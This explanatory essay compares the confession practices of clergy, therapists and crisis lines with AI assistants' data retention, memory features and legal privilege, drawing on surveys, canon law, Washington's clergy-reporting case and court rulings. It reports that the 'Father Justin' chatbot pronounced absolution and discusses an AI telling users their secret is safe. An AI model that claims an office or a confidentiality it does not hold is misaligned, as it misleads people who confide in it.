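# What clergy, therapists and crisis lines learned about receiving confessions, and what of it applies to AI assistants

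## Who hears a disclosure: clergy, therapists, crisis workers and AI assistants

A disclosure is the act of telling a person or a system something private that is risky to reveal. A confession is a disclosure of one's own wrongdoing, real or believed. Clergy, psychotherapists and crisis-line workers have long received both, and each profession has rules about what the listener must keep secret, when to warn somebody, when to send the person on to better help, how close to get, and what to do about someone who comes back every day. In the 2020s people began to make the same disclosures to AI assistants, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that hold a conversation in ordinary language. The professions wrote their rules for human listeners, and whether a rule still makes sense for an assistant depends on which assumptions about the listener it is based on.

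### The human listeners

A confessor is a priest who hears people confess their sins. In the Catholic rite of sacramental confession, the penitent names the sins, expresses sorrow and accepts a penance, usually a prayer or some act of repair. The priest then speaks the words of absolution, which Catholics understand as God's forgiveness given through the priest. People confess adultery, theft, cruelty to their children, and many wrongs that have no legal consequences. A screen often hides the penitent's face, the exchange may take five minutes, and the priest need not have met the person before. Clergy in other traditions, and chaplains in hospitals, prisons and armies, hear similar things, often without a rite and with little to offer except attention, counsel and prayer.

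Psychotherapists treat people who tell them about abuse they have suffered or committed, drinking, violent fantasies and plans to kill themselves. A licensed professional works with the person on the problem, typically once a week for months or years, so that they suffer less or behave differently. Therapists do not offer forgiveness. Treatment depends heavily on continuity. The therapist keeps notes, recognizes when a patient's story about their father has changed over the months, and plans each session from the last one.

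Crisis-line workers answer calls, texts and online messages from people in acute distress, many of whom are thinking about suicide. Samaritans provides this service in Britain and Ireland, and the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline does so in the United States. Many of the workers are trained volunteers without a clinical licence. They keep people company during a crisis and, in some services, can connect them to emergency help. Callers need not give a name, and those who ring again the next night will usually reach a different person. That person will therefore usually know very little about the caller's earlier conversations, as is also true of an AI assistant that keeps no memory of past chats.

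### Who confides in an assistant

OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as Kwesi, Cao and colleagues report in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026). They report that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so the estimate comes to roughly one user in 800. They put this volume at several times that of the 988 crisis line. The comparison needs care because a person who dials 988 has decided to ask for crisis help, while a person who writes something alarming to ChatGPT may have opened it for another reason. The estimate also leaves out confessions of wrongdoing and thoughts of violence against others.

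Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 American adults who use a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Of these, 74.3% used ChatGPT for this purpose, 19.5% used Gemini and 7.9% used Microsoft's Copilot, so general-purpose products were much more common than companionship apps. Sixty-one percent had received mental health care at some point, and 18.6% were receiving it at the time, so a fair number of people use an assistant while also seeing a therapist. Because everyone in the sample already confided in chatbots, the survey can show who does so but not how common it is.

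The reasons people give for confiding in chatbots are partly practical. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support. About half described professional help as too expensive or out of reach. Others wanted a listener outside their own lives. One woman felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her. One man used a chatbot to discuss worries about his weight because he did not want to burden his wife with them and thought they were too small for a therapist.

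People may confide in a chatbot even when they don't believe somebody is there. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users who had all at some time experienced a chatbot's replies as empathic. Most did not believe that an AI could share their feelings or care about them as a human does, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that "this is not a person". They still disclosed more than they otherwise would have, because the replies showed a detailed grasp of their situation and were useful.

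### The model, the memory feature and the company

Someone who types a confession into an assistant reaches three recipients, and "the AI" is a loose name for all of them.

The model is the program that writes the reply. It works from the text it is given, which includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software has added. Writing a reply does not change the model, so when the person opens a new chat, the model itself retains nothing from the old one. However, if the company later uses the chat to train a new model, that model can memorise parts of it, and Kwesi and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to extract emotional disclosures memorised this way.

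A memory feature saves facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the text of later ones. The model "remembers" a user roughly as a locum doctor "remembers" a patient after reading the file. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, where before it had only a list of saved items, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources, and notes that the feature does not retain every detail. Memory is on by default in ChatGPT (Popular Science), in Gemini (Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*) and on individual plans for Anthropic's Claude.

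Google and Anthropic differ in how their assistants' memory handles sensitive subjects. Gemini with memory on may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Claude's memory leaves out health, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Even if the user opts in, it leaves out criminal history, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. An admitted theft or assault would plausibly count as criminal history, so Claude's memory may leave out a confession that a priest or therapist would find hard to forget.

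The company is the recipient that users see least. It stores the conversation word for word, and both software and staff may read it. Google (2026) explains in the October version of its Gemini privacy hub that human reviewers, some of them outside contractors, read a subset of chats to improve its services and enforce its rules. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors get them, but still asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes automated systems that flag chats for breaches of the company's usage policy. Such monitoring can pick up threats of violence, some of which have reached the police.

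These pages, together with OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, give the following periods for ordinary consumer accounts in the second half of 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No fixed period; the user can delete it at any time |
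| After the user deletes it | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have read remain for up to 3 years | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary or "incognito" chat | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Longer retention | Where security or legal obligations require it | Where security, fraud prevention or legal purposes require it | Up to 2 years for flagged chats; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
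| Memory feature | On by default | On by default | On by default; sensitive topics only if the user opts in |

For a person who has confessed something serious, the exceptions to the standard retention periods matter more than the periods themselves. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the scores that its safety software gave the chat for up to seven. A chat full of violent thoughts is more likely to be flagged than a chat about recipes, so the disclosures that people would most want deleted may well be kept the longest. Court orders can also affect how long a company keeps users' chats, as one did for OpenAI during its litigation with The New York Times.

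Temporary chats keep a conversation out of the user's history and out of memory, but the company still holds a copy for a while. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can also draw on existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before sending the first message. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI may use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations even when memory is off, and users can't turn this off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this practice, which the company has been developing since at least May 2026 to catch danger that builds up gradually.

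Suppose a man tells ChatGPT one night that he stole from his brother, and regrets telling it the next morning. If he deletes the chat, it disappears from his screen immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. A memory that ChatGPT saved from the chat may remain, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately, so he has to delete both to remove the confession. If he only turns memory off, the chat remains, and ChatGPT may create a new memory from it if he later turns memory back on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the theft but doesn't delete the information from its source. If he had used Gemini and a reviewer had already read the chat, deleting the chat and the memory would not remove the reviewer's copy.

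### What users believe about who can read their words

Few people picture this when they confide. Of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 17 had only vague notions of how companies might store or use what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies. Seven believed that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, covered their chats. HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and most chatbot services fall outside it. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and assumed that the terms she had clicked through for ChatGPT contained the same promise. The interviews took place in August and September 2024, before ChatGPT's memory drew on whole chat histories, and 21 people are too few to estimate how common such beliefs are among the public. They still show the direction of the error, since these users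 overestimated their protection by assuming the assistant had a therapist's legal duties.

Others expect no protection at all. In the 2026 survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 59 of the 354 participants (16.7%) wrote that no privacy control gives meaningful protection. Their fears ranged from a prying spouse to the courts, and one participant worried that being too honest about mental health could lead to a police visit.

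Participants in the survey mainly rated privacy controls. Each saw four out of nine, one at a time, and answered whether having that control would make them more or less willing to confide in a chatbot. A button for deleting a conversation rated highest. Compared with that button, a switch for the memory feature had 0.40 times the odds of a higher willingness rating, and an opt-out from model training had 0.31 times the odds. Many participants did not understand how training worked, and some first learned from the opt-out that their words might be used for it. Of those who saw the delete button, 46% had already used one to delete sensitive conversations. These were answers about imagined chatbots, and people in the middle of a crisis may choose differently. The preference for deletion was still strong, but deleting a conversation may leave a saved memory or a reviewer's copy in place.

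### Five things a rule may presuppose

A professional rule about disclosures usually rests on unstated assumptions about the listener. To see whether the rule fits an AI assistant, one can ask whether it depends on the listener remembering, being able to tell others, being able to act, having needs of their own, or holding an office. A rule may depend on several of these. The model, the memory feature and the company each need a separate answer, because the same rule can be urgent for one of them and irrelevant to another.

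A promise of secrecy matters because the priest or therapist still knows the secret after the conversation ends. Whether an AI assistant remembers it depends on which part of the system is meant. The model by itself retains nothing from the conversation, a memory feature keeps a selection, and the company stores every word, a more exact record than any confessor could keep. How being remembered affects the person who confides is a separate question.

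A listener who knows something may have no way to tell others. In an ordinary chat, the model's output goes only to whoever is at the keyboard, usually the person who confided. But one participant in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues imagined friends coming over and asking the chatbot about him, and its memory feature could then reveal what he had told it. The company that runs the chatbot has far more ways to tell others. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT and has announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for it to alert. Google processes users' information to comply with enforceable government requests.

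Some rules require the listener to act, for example by telephoning a relative, arranging a hospital bed or sending an ambulance. A model in a plain chat can urge a person to call for help but cannot make the call. Connected apps allow it to do more. Gemini, for example, can already place calls and send messages for a user who has set it up to do so. The company that runs the model can act itself, but its staff were not in the conversation and may know the person only by their account.

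Human listeners also have their own needs and desires. They get tired or frightened, become attracted to a patient, or depend on the fee. Much of what therapists call boundaries, the limits on the helper's role, exists to protect the patient from these needs and desires, and some people turn to chatbots to avoid them altogether. One person interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues thought that therapists withheld help until the next paid appointment, and another had met therapists who brought their own problems into the session. Whether a model has anything like needs is an open question in philosophy, but the company that runs it clearly has interests. In the 2026 survey, 24 participants saw the use of their chats for training as the company profiting from their distress.

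An office is a role that an institution confers and can take away. Ordination and a bishop's permission allow a priest to absolve. A licence allows a therapist to treat patients, imposes legal duties, and gives unhappy patients somewhere to complain. Even an unpaid crisis volunteer answers to the organisation that trained them. AI assistants hold no such office, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for diagnosis, treatment or other professional help. The seven people who thought HIPAA covered their chats were treating the assistant as if it held one.

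## The Catholic seal of confession, Washington State's reporting law and two machine confessors

The seal of confession, the Catholic rule that a priest may never reveal what a penitent confessed, is the strictest secrecy rule of any profession. Its strictness shows what a promise of secrecy assumes about the listener, and its conflict with child-protection law shows the harm such a promise can allow.

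### From the Fourth Lateran Council to the present code

*AI Jesus might 'listen' to your confession* (Pierce, 2024) describes how churches in the first centuries encouraged people to confess grave sins such as idolatry in public, and how private confession to a priest had largely replaced public penance by the Middle Ages. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops in Rome, issued a rule of church law, canon 21, that required every Catholic past the age of discretion to confess all their sins to their own parish priest at least once a year. Anyone who refused faced exclusion from the Church in life and burial without Christian rites.

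The same canon required the priest to keep confessions secret. In the English version in the Medieval Sourcebook, he must take care not to make the sinner known "by word, sign, or any other manner". If he needed advice about a hard case, he could ask for it without mentioning the person. A priest who revealed a confessed sin was to lose his office and spend the rest of his life doing penance in a strict monastery. The bishops probably put both duties in one canon because villagers had to tell everything to a man they saw regularly, and without secrecy the yearly confession would have given him great power over them.

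Confession gained a physical protection in the sixteenth century, when Charles Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, installed the first confessionals, booths with a barrier between priest and penitent. One purpose of the barrier, according to Pierce, was to keep the penitent anonymous, and a priest who doesn't know who is speaking has less to reveal. The other was to prevent abuses such as sexual misconduct.

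Canon 983 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, the present form of the seal, forbids a confessor to betray a penitent "in words or in any manner and for any reason". Interpreters, and anyone else who learns of sins from a confession, must keep the secret too.

A less well-known rule, canon 984, forbids a confessor to use what he heard to the penitent's detriment, "even when any danger of revelation is excluded". Suppose a man confesses that he stole from his brother, and the priest had been about to put him in charge of the parish accounts. The priest may not choose somebody else because of the confession, even if nobody would learn of the theft. The canon's second paragraph bars anyone in authority from using knowledge from confession in governing others.

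Canon 1386 of the Church's revised penal law sets the penalties (Holy See Press Office, 2021). A confessor who directly violates the seal is excommunicated automatically, without a trial, and only the Holy See can lift the excommunication. An indirect violation, such as a hint that could let others guess the secret, is punished according to its gravity. The canon also punishes anyone who uses a technical device to record what the priest or penitent says in a confession, "either real or simulated", or who spreads it through the media.

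### Why the Church allows no exception

The Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican tribunal that deals with matters of conscience, defended the seal in a 2019 note, after abuse scandals had led to calls for the Church to bring its rules into line with state law. One practical reason it gave was that penitents can't speak freely unless they are always certain that what they say will stay in the confessional.

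The other reason is theological, and it explains why the seal has no exceptions. According to the Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), a priest in confession listens in the name of God and learns the sins "not as man, but as God". He does not know them as a man, and could swear to that with a clear conscience. He therefore may not deliberately recall a confession, and he must suppress any involuntary memory of it. He may not raise its contents outside the sacrament, even with the penitent, unless the penitent explicitly permits it. The penitent cannot release him from secrecy, because the duty comes from God.

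The Church treats professional secrets differently. The same note quotes the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which lets professionals reveal a secret in exceptional cases, where silence would cause very grave harm that only disclosure can avoid. So the Church accepts the kind of balancing familiar to therapists, but not for confession. If God imposed the secrecy of confession, no bishop or legislature has the authority to weigh it against a child's safety, as someone could with a promise between people.

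Someone who does not share the theology can still accept the practical reason for the seal, but it supports a weaker rule. If the Church announced a single, clearly worded exception, penitents could still be certain that their other sins would stay secret. The practical argument against the exception would then depend on the prediction that people who had committed that one sin would stop confessing it.

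The Penitentiary also bars priests from making surrender to the police a condition of absolution, on the principle that nobody has to incriminate himself. But absolution requires sincere repentance and a firm intention not to repeat the wrong, so a penitent who means to go on abusing a child cannot receive it. If the penitent is the victim, the Penitentiary says the priest should explain the person's rights and how to report the offence to the state or the Church.

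### The objection from hidden abuse

A priest who hears a father confess to abusing his daughter may be the only person outside the house who knows. He can refuse absolution and plead with the father to turn himself in, but if the father does nothing, the priest must still tell no one and leave the girl with him. The seal protects the father at the risk of further harm to a child who had no part in the confession and never agreed to the secrecy. Even if the father is sincerely sorry, he may abuse her again.

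Washington State's legislature acted on this objection in 2025. Many American states have mandated reporting, a legal duty on certain people to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5375* (2025) lists the people who already had this duty in Washington, including teachers, nurses, psychologists, pharmacists and police officers. They must report within 48 hours of having reasonable cause to believe that a child has suffered abuse or neglect. Clergy were not on the list and had to report only certain abuse by people they supervised, unless they had learned of it in confession.

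Senate Bill 5375 required clergy of all faiths to report child abuse, with no exception for confession. It passed by 64 votes to 31 in the House and 28 to 20 in the Senate, and Governor Bob Ferguson, a Catholic, signed it on 2 May. A priest who kept silent would have faced up to 364 days in jail and a fine of up to $5,000. He could still have refused to testify in court about the same confession (Cornfield, 2025, *New law requires clergy in Washington to report child abuse*).

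Senator Noel Frame, who sponsored the bill, told Cornfield, "You never put somebody's conscience above the protection of a child." Survivors of abuse and former Jehovah's Witnesses testified that existing law sheltered perpetrators and that religious bodies could not be trusted to police themselves. Frame had begun her campaign after reading about a lawsuit that accused a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation in Spokane of covering up abuse by an elder, but the Catholic rite came to dominate the argument over the bill.

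Opponents said that confession brings abusers to someone who can urge them to stop. Republican legislators argued that if priests had to report, abusers would stop confiding in them and do more harm. The Church's practical reason for the seal depends on the same prediction, which is very hard to test because the seal forbids priests to disclose how often they hear of abuse or what penitents do afterwards. The benefit of a reporting duty is uncertain for the same reason. The duty helps only if abusers or victims still speak of abuse in confession once they know the priest must report it, and if the priest can tell who is behind the screen.

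### The lawsuit and the settlement

Eleven Catholic clergy, including Archbishop Paul Etienne of Seattle, sued on 29 May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Etienne v. Ferguson*. They accepted that the state could require clergy to report abuse in most settings, and objected only to having to report what they heard in confession. The federal government joined the case on their side. It argued that the law denied priests equal protection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Paul D Etienne v Robert Ferguson*.

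Judge David Estudillo of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington blocked the law as it applied to Catholic confession on 18 July, nine days before it was to take effect. In his *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he reasoned that the law plainly burdened religion because a priest who heard of abuse would have to choose between jail and excommunication. American courts often uphold such burdens when a law is neutral and applies equally to everyone. To decide whether this law met that standard, Estudillo considered the state's purpose of protecting children and looked for other people whom the state allowed to keep silent about abuse.

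He found some. Parents had no duty to report. More awkwardly for the state, at about the same time as the legislature took away the clergy's privilege, it widened the one for lawyers. Another law, with the same starting date, exempted lawyers employed by universities from reporting what they learned while representing a client. The state replied that the exemption kept legal clinics working, and some law schools in Washington do run clinics that serve children, but the law's text covered every lawyer a university employed.

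A law that treats religion worse than comparable secular activity must pass a much harder test, called strict scrutiny. The state has to show that the law serves an interest of the highest order and burdens religion no more than that interest requires. Estudillo thought Washington would probably fail this test because about 25 states had made clergy report abuse while exempting the confessional, so a less restrictive law was possible.

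Etienne proposed an alternative to reporting. A priest who heard of abuse could encourage the penitent to report himself, or invite the penitent to talk again outside confession. The priest would have to report anything he learned in that second conversation. A frightened teenager might well accept the invitation. The proposal is weakest when the penitent is an abuser, the case that troubles critics most, because an abuser who understood the difference between the two conversations would have good reason to decline.

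The state settled in October. The final judgment permanently bars officials from enforcing the duty to report when the information came solely from Catholic confession or another conversation with clergy that state law treats as privileged (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Motion to Enter Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment*, 2025). Clergy must still report what they learn in any other way, as the Washington State Attorney General's Office stressed. If a priest hears of a beating in confession and later sees the child's bruises in the parish school, he must report what he saw. Becket (2025), the religious-liberty group that helped represent the priests, welcomed a result that let the state prevent abuse without forcing priests to break their vows.

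Washington lost because it had singled out clergy, so the judgment does not establish that secrecy outweighs a child's safety. Both sides agreed not to appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. A state that abolished the privilege for both clergy and lawyers would be a different case. According to the Seattle Times' *WA backs off requiring clergy to report abuse learned in confession*, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Texas and West Virginia are among the few states that require clergy to report even what they hear in confession.

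Lawmakers and judges elsewhere have since kept confession exempt from reporting duties. French legislators withdrew a clause that would have made priests report what they hear in confession (The Catholic Herald, *French MPs drop bid to breach seal of confession*, June 2026). In July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court held that religious leaders need not report abuse they learn of through confession or a confidential disclosure (Romney, 2026, *Religious leaders not required to report child abuse, Arizona Supreme Court rules*). A new British law also leaves clergy with no legal duty to report abuse disclosed in confession (Premier Christian News, *New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse*).

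Washington's list of mandated reporters contains occupations in which people meet children or families, and AI companies are not on it. Under this statute, a contractor who reviews chats and reads that a user is beating his son may report it, like any other member of the public, but does not have to. The company could sometimes identify the user more easily than a priest could, because it may have an email address when the priest has only a voice behind a screen. But it would often find it harder to judge whether the account was true, since the text might be fiction and a reviewer who reads it later cannot ask the user about it.

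### An AI Jesus in a booth and a chatbot that absolved

Two projects have put software in the confessor's place. In autumn 2024, a Catholic church in Switzerland placed an AI Jesus in one of its confessionals for two months. The project, "Deus in Machina" ("God in the machine"), came from the University of Lucerne and combined religion, technology and art. Visitors entered the booth and asked questions of an animated Jesus on a monitor behind the latticework. The project's makers had supplied the program with theological texts. They advised visitors, who had to confirm that they were using the avatar at their own risk, not to disclose personal information.

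Pierce, a historian of Christian worship, explains that the machine was not hearing confessions, despite some headlines, but was still disturbed that the makers had used a real confessional. For more than four centuries, Catholics have learned to treat a booth with a lattice as the place to say what they would say nowhere else, but the notice asked them to say nothing personal. Some users already assume that an ordinary chatbot owes them the same confidentiality as a therapist. A confessional might strengthen that expectation, and a printed warning may not be enough to undo it.

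The second project went further. Catholic Answers, a media organisation in San Diego, created "Father Justin", a three-dimensional AI character in the role of a priest. Mattingly reports in *Can AI Robots Offer Advice That Heals Souls?* that when a user confessed to anger about "the deployment of AI chatbots in inappropriate places", Father Justin gave biblical advice and set a penance of three Our Fathers. It then said, "And now, I absolve you of your sins", and finished the formula in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Many Catholics online were appalled.

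The words had no effect under the Church's rules. Pierce's explanation is that an AI cannot authentically absolve anyone because it has no experience of a body, emotions or hope for transcendence. Thomas Rausch, a theologian at Loyola Marymount University, gave USA Today a simpler reason when he commented on the AI Jesus. Under canons 965 and 966, only a priest whom the Church has authorised can hear a confession.

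Rausch's explanation fits the law better, because the same canons exclude many people who have bodies, emotions and hope. A nun with forty years' experience of counselling cannot absolve. A priest ordinarily cannot either unless he has the "faculty", the permission to hear confessions that comes with certain posts or from a bishop or religious superior. Bishops and superiors may grant it only to priests they have found suitable, by examination or otherwise, and they can revoke it for a grave reason. The one general exception is that any priest may absolve a penitent in danger of death. Church law penalises people who attempt to give absolution without the power to do so.

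Absolution therefore depends on holding an office, and improving a model would not bring it any closer to holding one. Father Justin's reply already followed the usual form quite well. Much of a confessor's other work requires no ordination, and Pierce can imagine a program that offers information, advice, referrals and limited spiritual counselling at any hour. An assistant could help a nervous Catholic recall what happens in confession, or find words for something shameful, and then refer them to a priest. If the person asks for absolution, the assistant should say that it cannot give it.

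A chatbot that pretends it can absolve sins could harm believers. The Church teaches that Catholics must confess grave sins individually to a priest, so someone who trusted Father Justin might believe a grave sin was forgiven and not confess it to a priest. Absolution available at any hour would be especially hazardous for people with scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having sinned.

A similar problem arises outside the Church. A man who stole money from his brother might ask an assistant whether he is forgiven. The brother can forgive him without being ordained, because he is the one who was wronged, but an assistant can't do it on the brother's behalf any more than a stranger could. It can help the man work out how to tell his brother and how to pay the money back.

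Dick, a legal scholar, argues that the American privilege for conversations with clergy could cover an AI that a church had formally endorsed for the role. A court may care mainly about what job the church has given the listener, while Catholic law on absolution also requires the listener to be a priest, which excludes an AI.

### Who could keep an assistant's secrets

The seal did not protect people who confided in Father Justin, because there was no priest and no sacrament. Whether a similar rule would make sense for assistants depends on which recipient of a confession it is meant to bind.

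The seal binds someone who knows a secret and could tell it. Keeping it takes effort for a priest, who remembers the man's face, meets the brother at Mass, and has to put the theft out of his mind. A model without a memory feature keeps no memory of the theft after the chat ends, so it has no promise to keep and deserves no credit for its silence. If such a model writes "your secret is safe with me", it is making a promise about the stored record that only the company can make, because the model has no control over that record.

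The company could hardly promise secrecy the way a priest does. The Washington clergy told the court that they would continue to keep the seal even if they faced criminal penalties. The seal is credible because people believe priests who say such things. A company with offices and shareholders is unlikely to accept prosecution to protect a user's confession.

However, a company can erase its copy of a confession, and then it has nothing to hand over. The Church can order a priest to suppress his memory of one, but he may fail. Erasure works only if it happens before anyone asks for the record. Keeping flagged chats for a long time undermines this protection, because those are the conversations that the police or a court would be most likely to want.

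These products also have no equivalent of the rule that a penitent cannot release the priest from the seal. Companies base privacy largely on users' consent. The user accepts the terms, chooses the settings and can open the history at any time, so a jealous husband can make his wife unlock her phone and show him her chats. If he pressed her to release her priest from the seal, the priest would still have to refuse to tell him what she confessed.

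### Canon 984 and the reuse of confided words

Companies usually respond to worries about confided material by making exposure less likely, as Google does when it disconnects chats from accounts. Canon 984 deals with a separate danger, that the listener will keep the secret and still use it against the person who told it. That danger exists wherever a company stores what users confide. The canon suggests a rule for such companies, that they should not use a disclosure in ways that harm the person who made it, even if nobody outside the company will ever find out.

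The Church has a broader version as well. According to the USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the edition of the American bishops' conference, a priest "can make no use" of what confession tells him about penitents' lives. The two versions give different answers when one applies them to an AI company:

| What the company does with a disclosure | Canon 984: no use to the person's detriment | Catechism: no use at all |
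|---|---|---|
| Shows advertisements for high-interest loans to a user who has admitted gambling debts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Trains a new model on a confession after removing the user's name | Allowed, if it cannot harm the user | Forbidden |
| Uses signs of suicidal intent in an earlier chat to make a later reply safer | Allowed | Forbidden |

The broader version would be hard to defend for assistants because it would end OpenAI's use of earlier conversations to catch danger, which is meant to protect the user. The narrower version permits that use and still rules out the loan advertisements, but it doesn't settle whether a company may train on confessions. Removing a name does not make a confession harmless if the details identify the user and the model can later reproduce them. Even without that risk, some users object to a company profiting from their distress, as participants told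 Kwesi and colleagues. A rule about detriment does not address that objection, but a company could do so by leaving sensitive conversations out of training unless the user opts in.

The narrower version has a drawback too. If a user admits using the assistant to defraud pensioners, a company that closes his account uses his words to his detriment. A priest can accept such a restriction because he did not supply the tools for the fraud, but the company did, and it would need an exception for continuing abuse of its own product. Users should be able to read that exception before they confide anything.

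Canon 984's paragraph on people in authority applies most clearly when an employer or a university provides the assistant. Church law supports it by separating the roles. The rector of a seminary is not to hear the confessions of students who live there unless they freely ask him to, and the seminary may not ask for a confessor's opinion when it decides whom to admit to ordination or dismiss. Similarly, if a student tells her university's assistant that she cheated in an exam, the university could deny its disciplinary office any access to her chats. Nobody can see whether a priest passed over a candidate because of something he heard in confession, but a computer system can log every member of staff who opens a record, and an outside auditor can read the log to check whether the rule is working.

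## Privilege in court: Jaffee v. Redmond and conversations with chatbots

A court may still order a listener who has promised secrecy to testify. Whether the listener must do so depends on privilege, a legal rule that keeps a conversation out of court evidence, rather than on confidentiality, the listener's duty not to pass on what somebody told them. Washington's 2025 law would have limited confidentiality but left privilege in place. A priest would have had to report abuse he heard of in confession, but could still have refused to testify about it.

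The American clergy privilege goes back to *People v. Phillips*, a New York case of 1813. Anthony Kohlmann, a Catholic priest, had returned stolen goods to their owner on behalf of a penitent, and he refused to tell the court who had given them to him. The court decided it could not make him answer. The U.S. Supreme Court did not give psychotherapists' patients similar protection in federal courts until 1996.

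### A police shooting and fifty counselling sessions

On 27 June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight at an apartment complex and shot and killed Ricky Allen. Redmond said Allen was chasing another man with a butcher knife and was about to stab him. Allen's relatives testified that he was unarmed and that Redmond had drawn her gun before she got out of her car.

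The administrator of Allen's estate sued Redmond and the village that employed her. Before the trial, the estate's lawyers learned that Redmond had attended about 50 counselling sessions after the shooting with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker who also worked for the village. They wanted Beyer's notes for Redmond's cross-examination because Redmond might have described the shooting differently in private. The judge ordered Beyer to hand over the notes, but neither she nor Redmond complied. When lawyers questioned them about the sessions, they refused to answer some questions and said they could not remember other details. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt the defence, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000.

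In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold an appeals court's decision to throw out the verdict. Justice Stevens reasoned for the majority that a physician can often treat a physical illness from an examination and test results, but a psychotherapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. He argued that patients who think their words may come out in court will hold back, and their treatment will suffer. All 50 states and the District of Columbia had already enacted some form of psychotherapist privilege, which Stevens took as evidence that it was needed.

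He also argued that courts would lose little evidence. Without a privilege, an officer in Redmond's position would probably not make damaging admissions to a therapist, so the other side would find none in the notes. This argument assumes that patients know about the risk and guard their words.

The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. Quoting an earlier case, the majority said an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all", because a patient has to know before speaking whether the conversation will stay private.

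Justice Scalia's dissent accused the majority of describing the privilege's benefits without mentioning that it would also cause "occasional injustice". Somebody with a valid claim or defence would lose because the privilege kept the proof in a therapist's notes out of court. He pointed out that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom could refuse to testify. He also asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients would not speak freely without it.

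Scalia was least sympathetic to people who admit past wrongdoing. He assumed for the sake of argument that Redmond had shot an innocent man without reason, and he saw no justification for letting her deny this in court while benefiting from admitting it to a therapist. The majority's answer has to be that without the privilege she would have admitted it to nobody, so the court would have learned nothing more and she would have gone untreated.

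### Rulings on chats with Claude and ChatGPT

*Jaffee* covers what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment. AI assistants have no licence, so their users must look to other legal rules for protection. The leading rulings of 2026 concern rules made for lawyers and lawsuits.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, pleaded not guilty in November 2025 to charges that included defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege over them. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), apparently the first American ruling on the question.

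Rakoff reasoned first that Claude is not a lawyer, and that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from the legal scholar Ira Robbins. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect both sides of a conversation, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. His third reason, which he thought a closer call, was that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude in the relevant sense, since Claude disclaims giving any. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, much as an accountant can when a lawyer needs one to understand a client's affairs.

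The reasoning about confidentiality applies well beyond legal questions, because a user who tells Claude about a theft has accepted a privacy policy too. But it may be too broad. Email providers also hold their customers' messages and hand some of them to the authorities, yet an email to a lawyer can still be privileged. The better ground for the decision is probably that Heppner's messages, unlike an email to a lawyer, did not go to a human professional.

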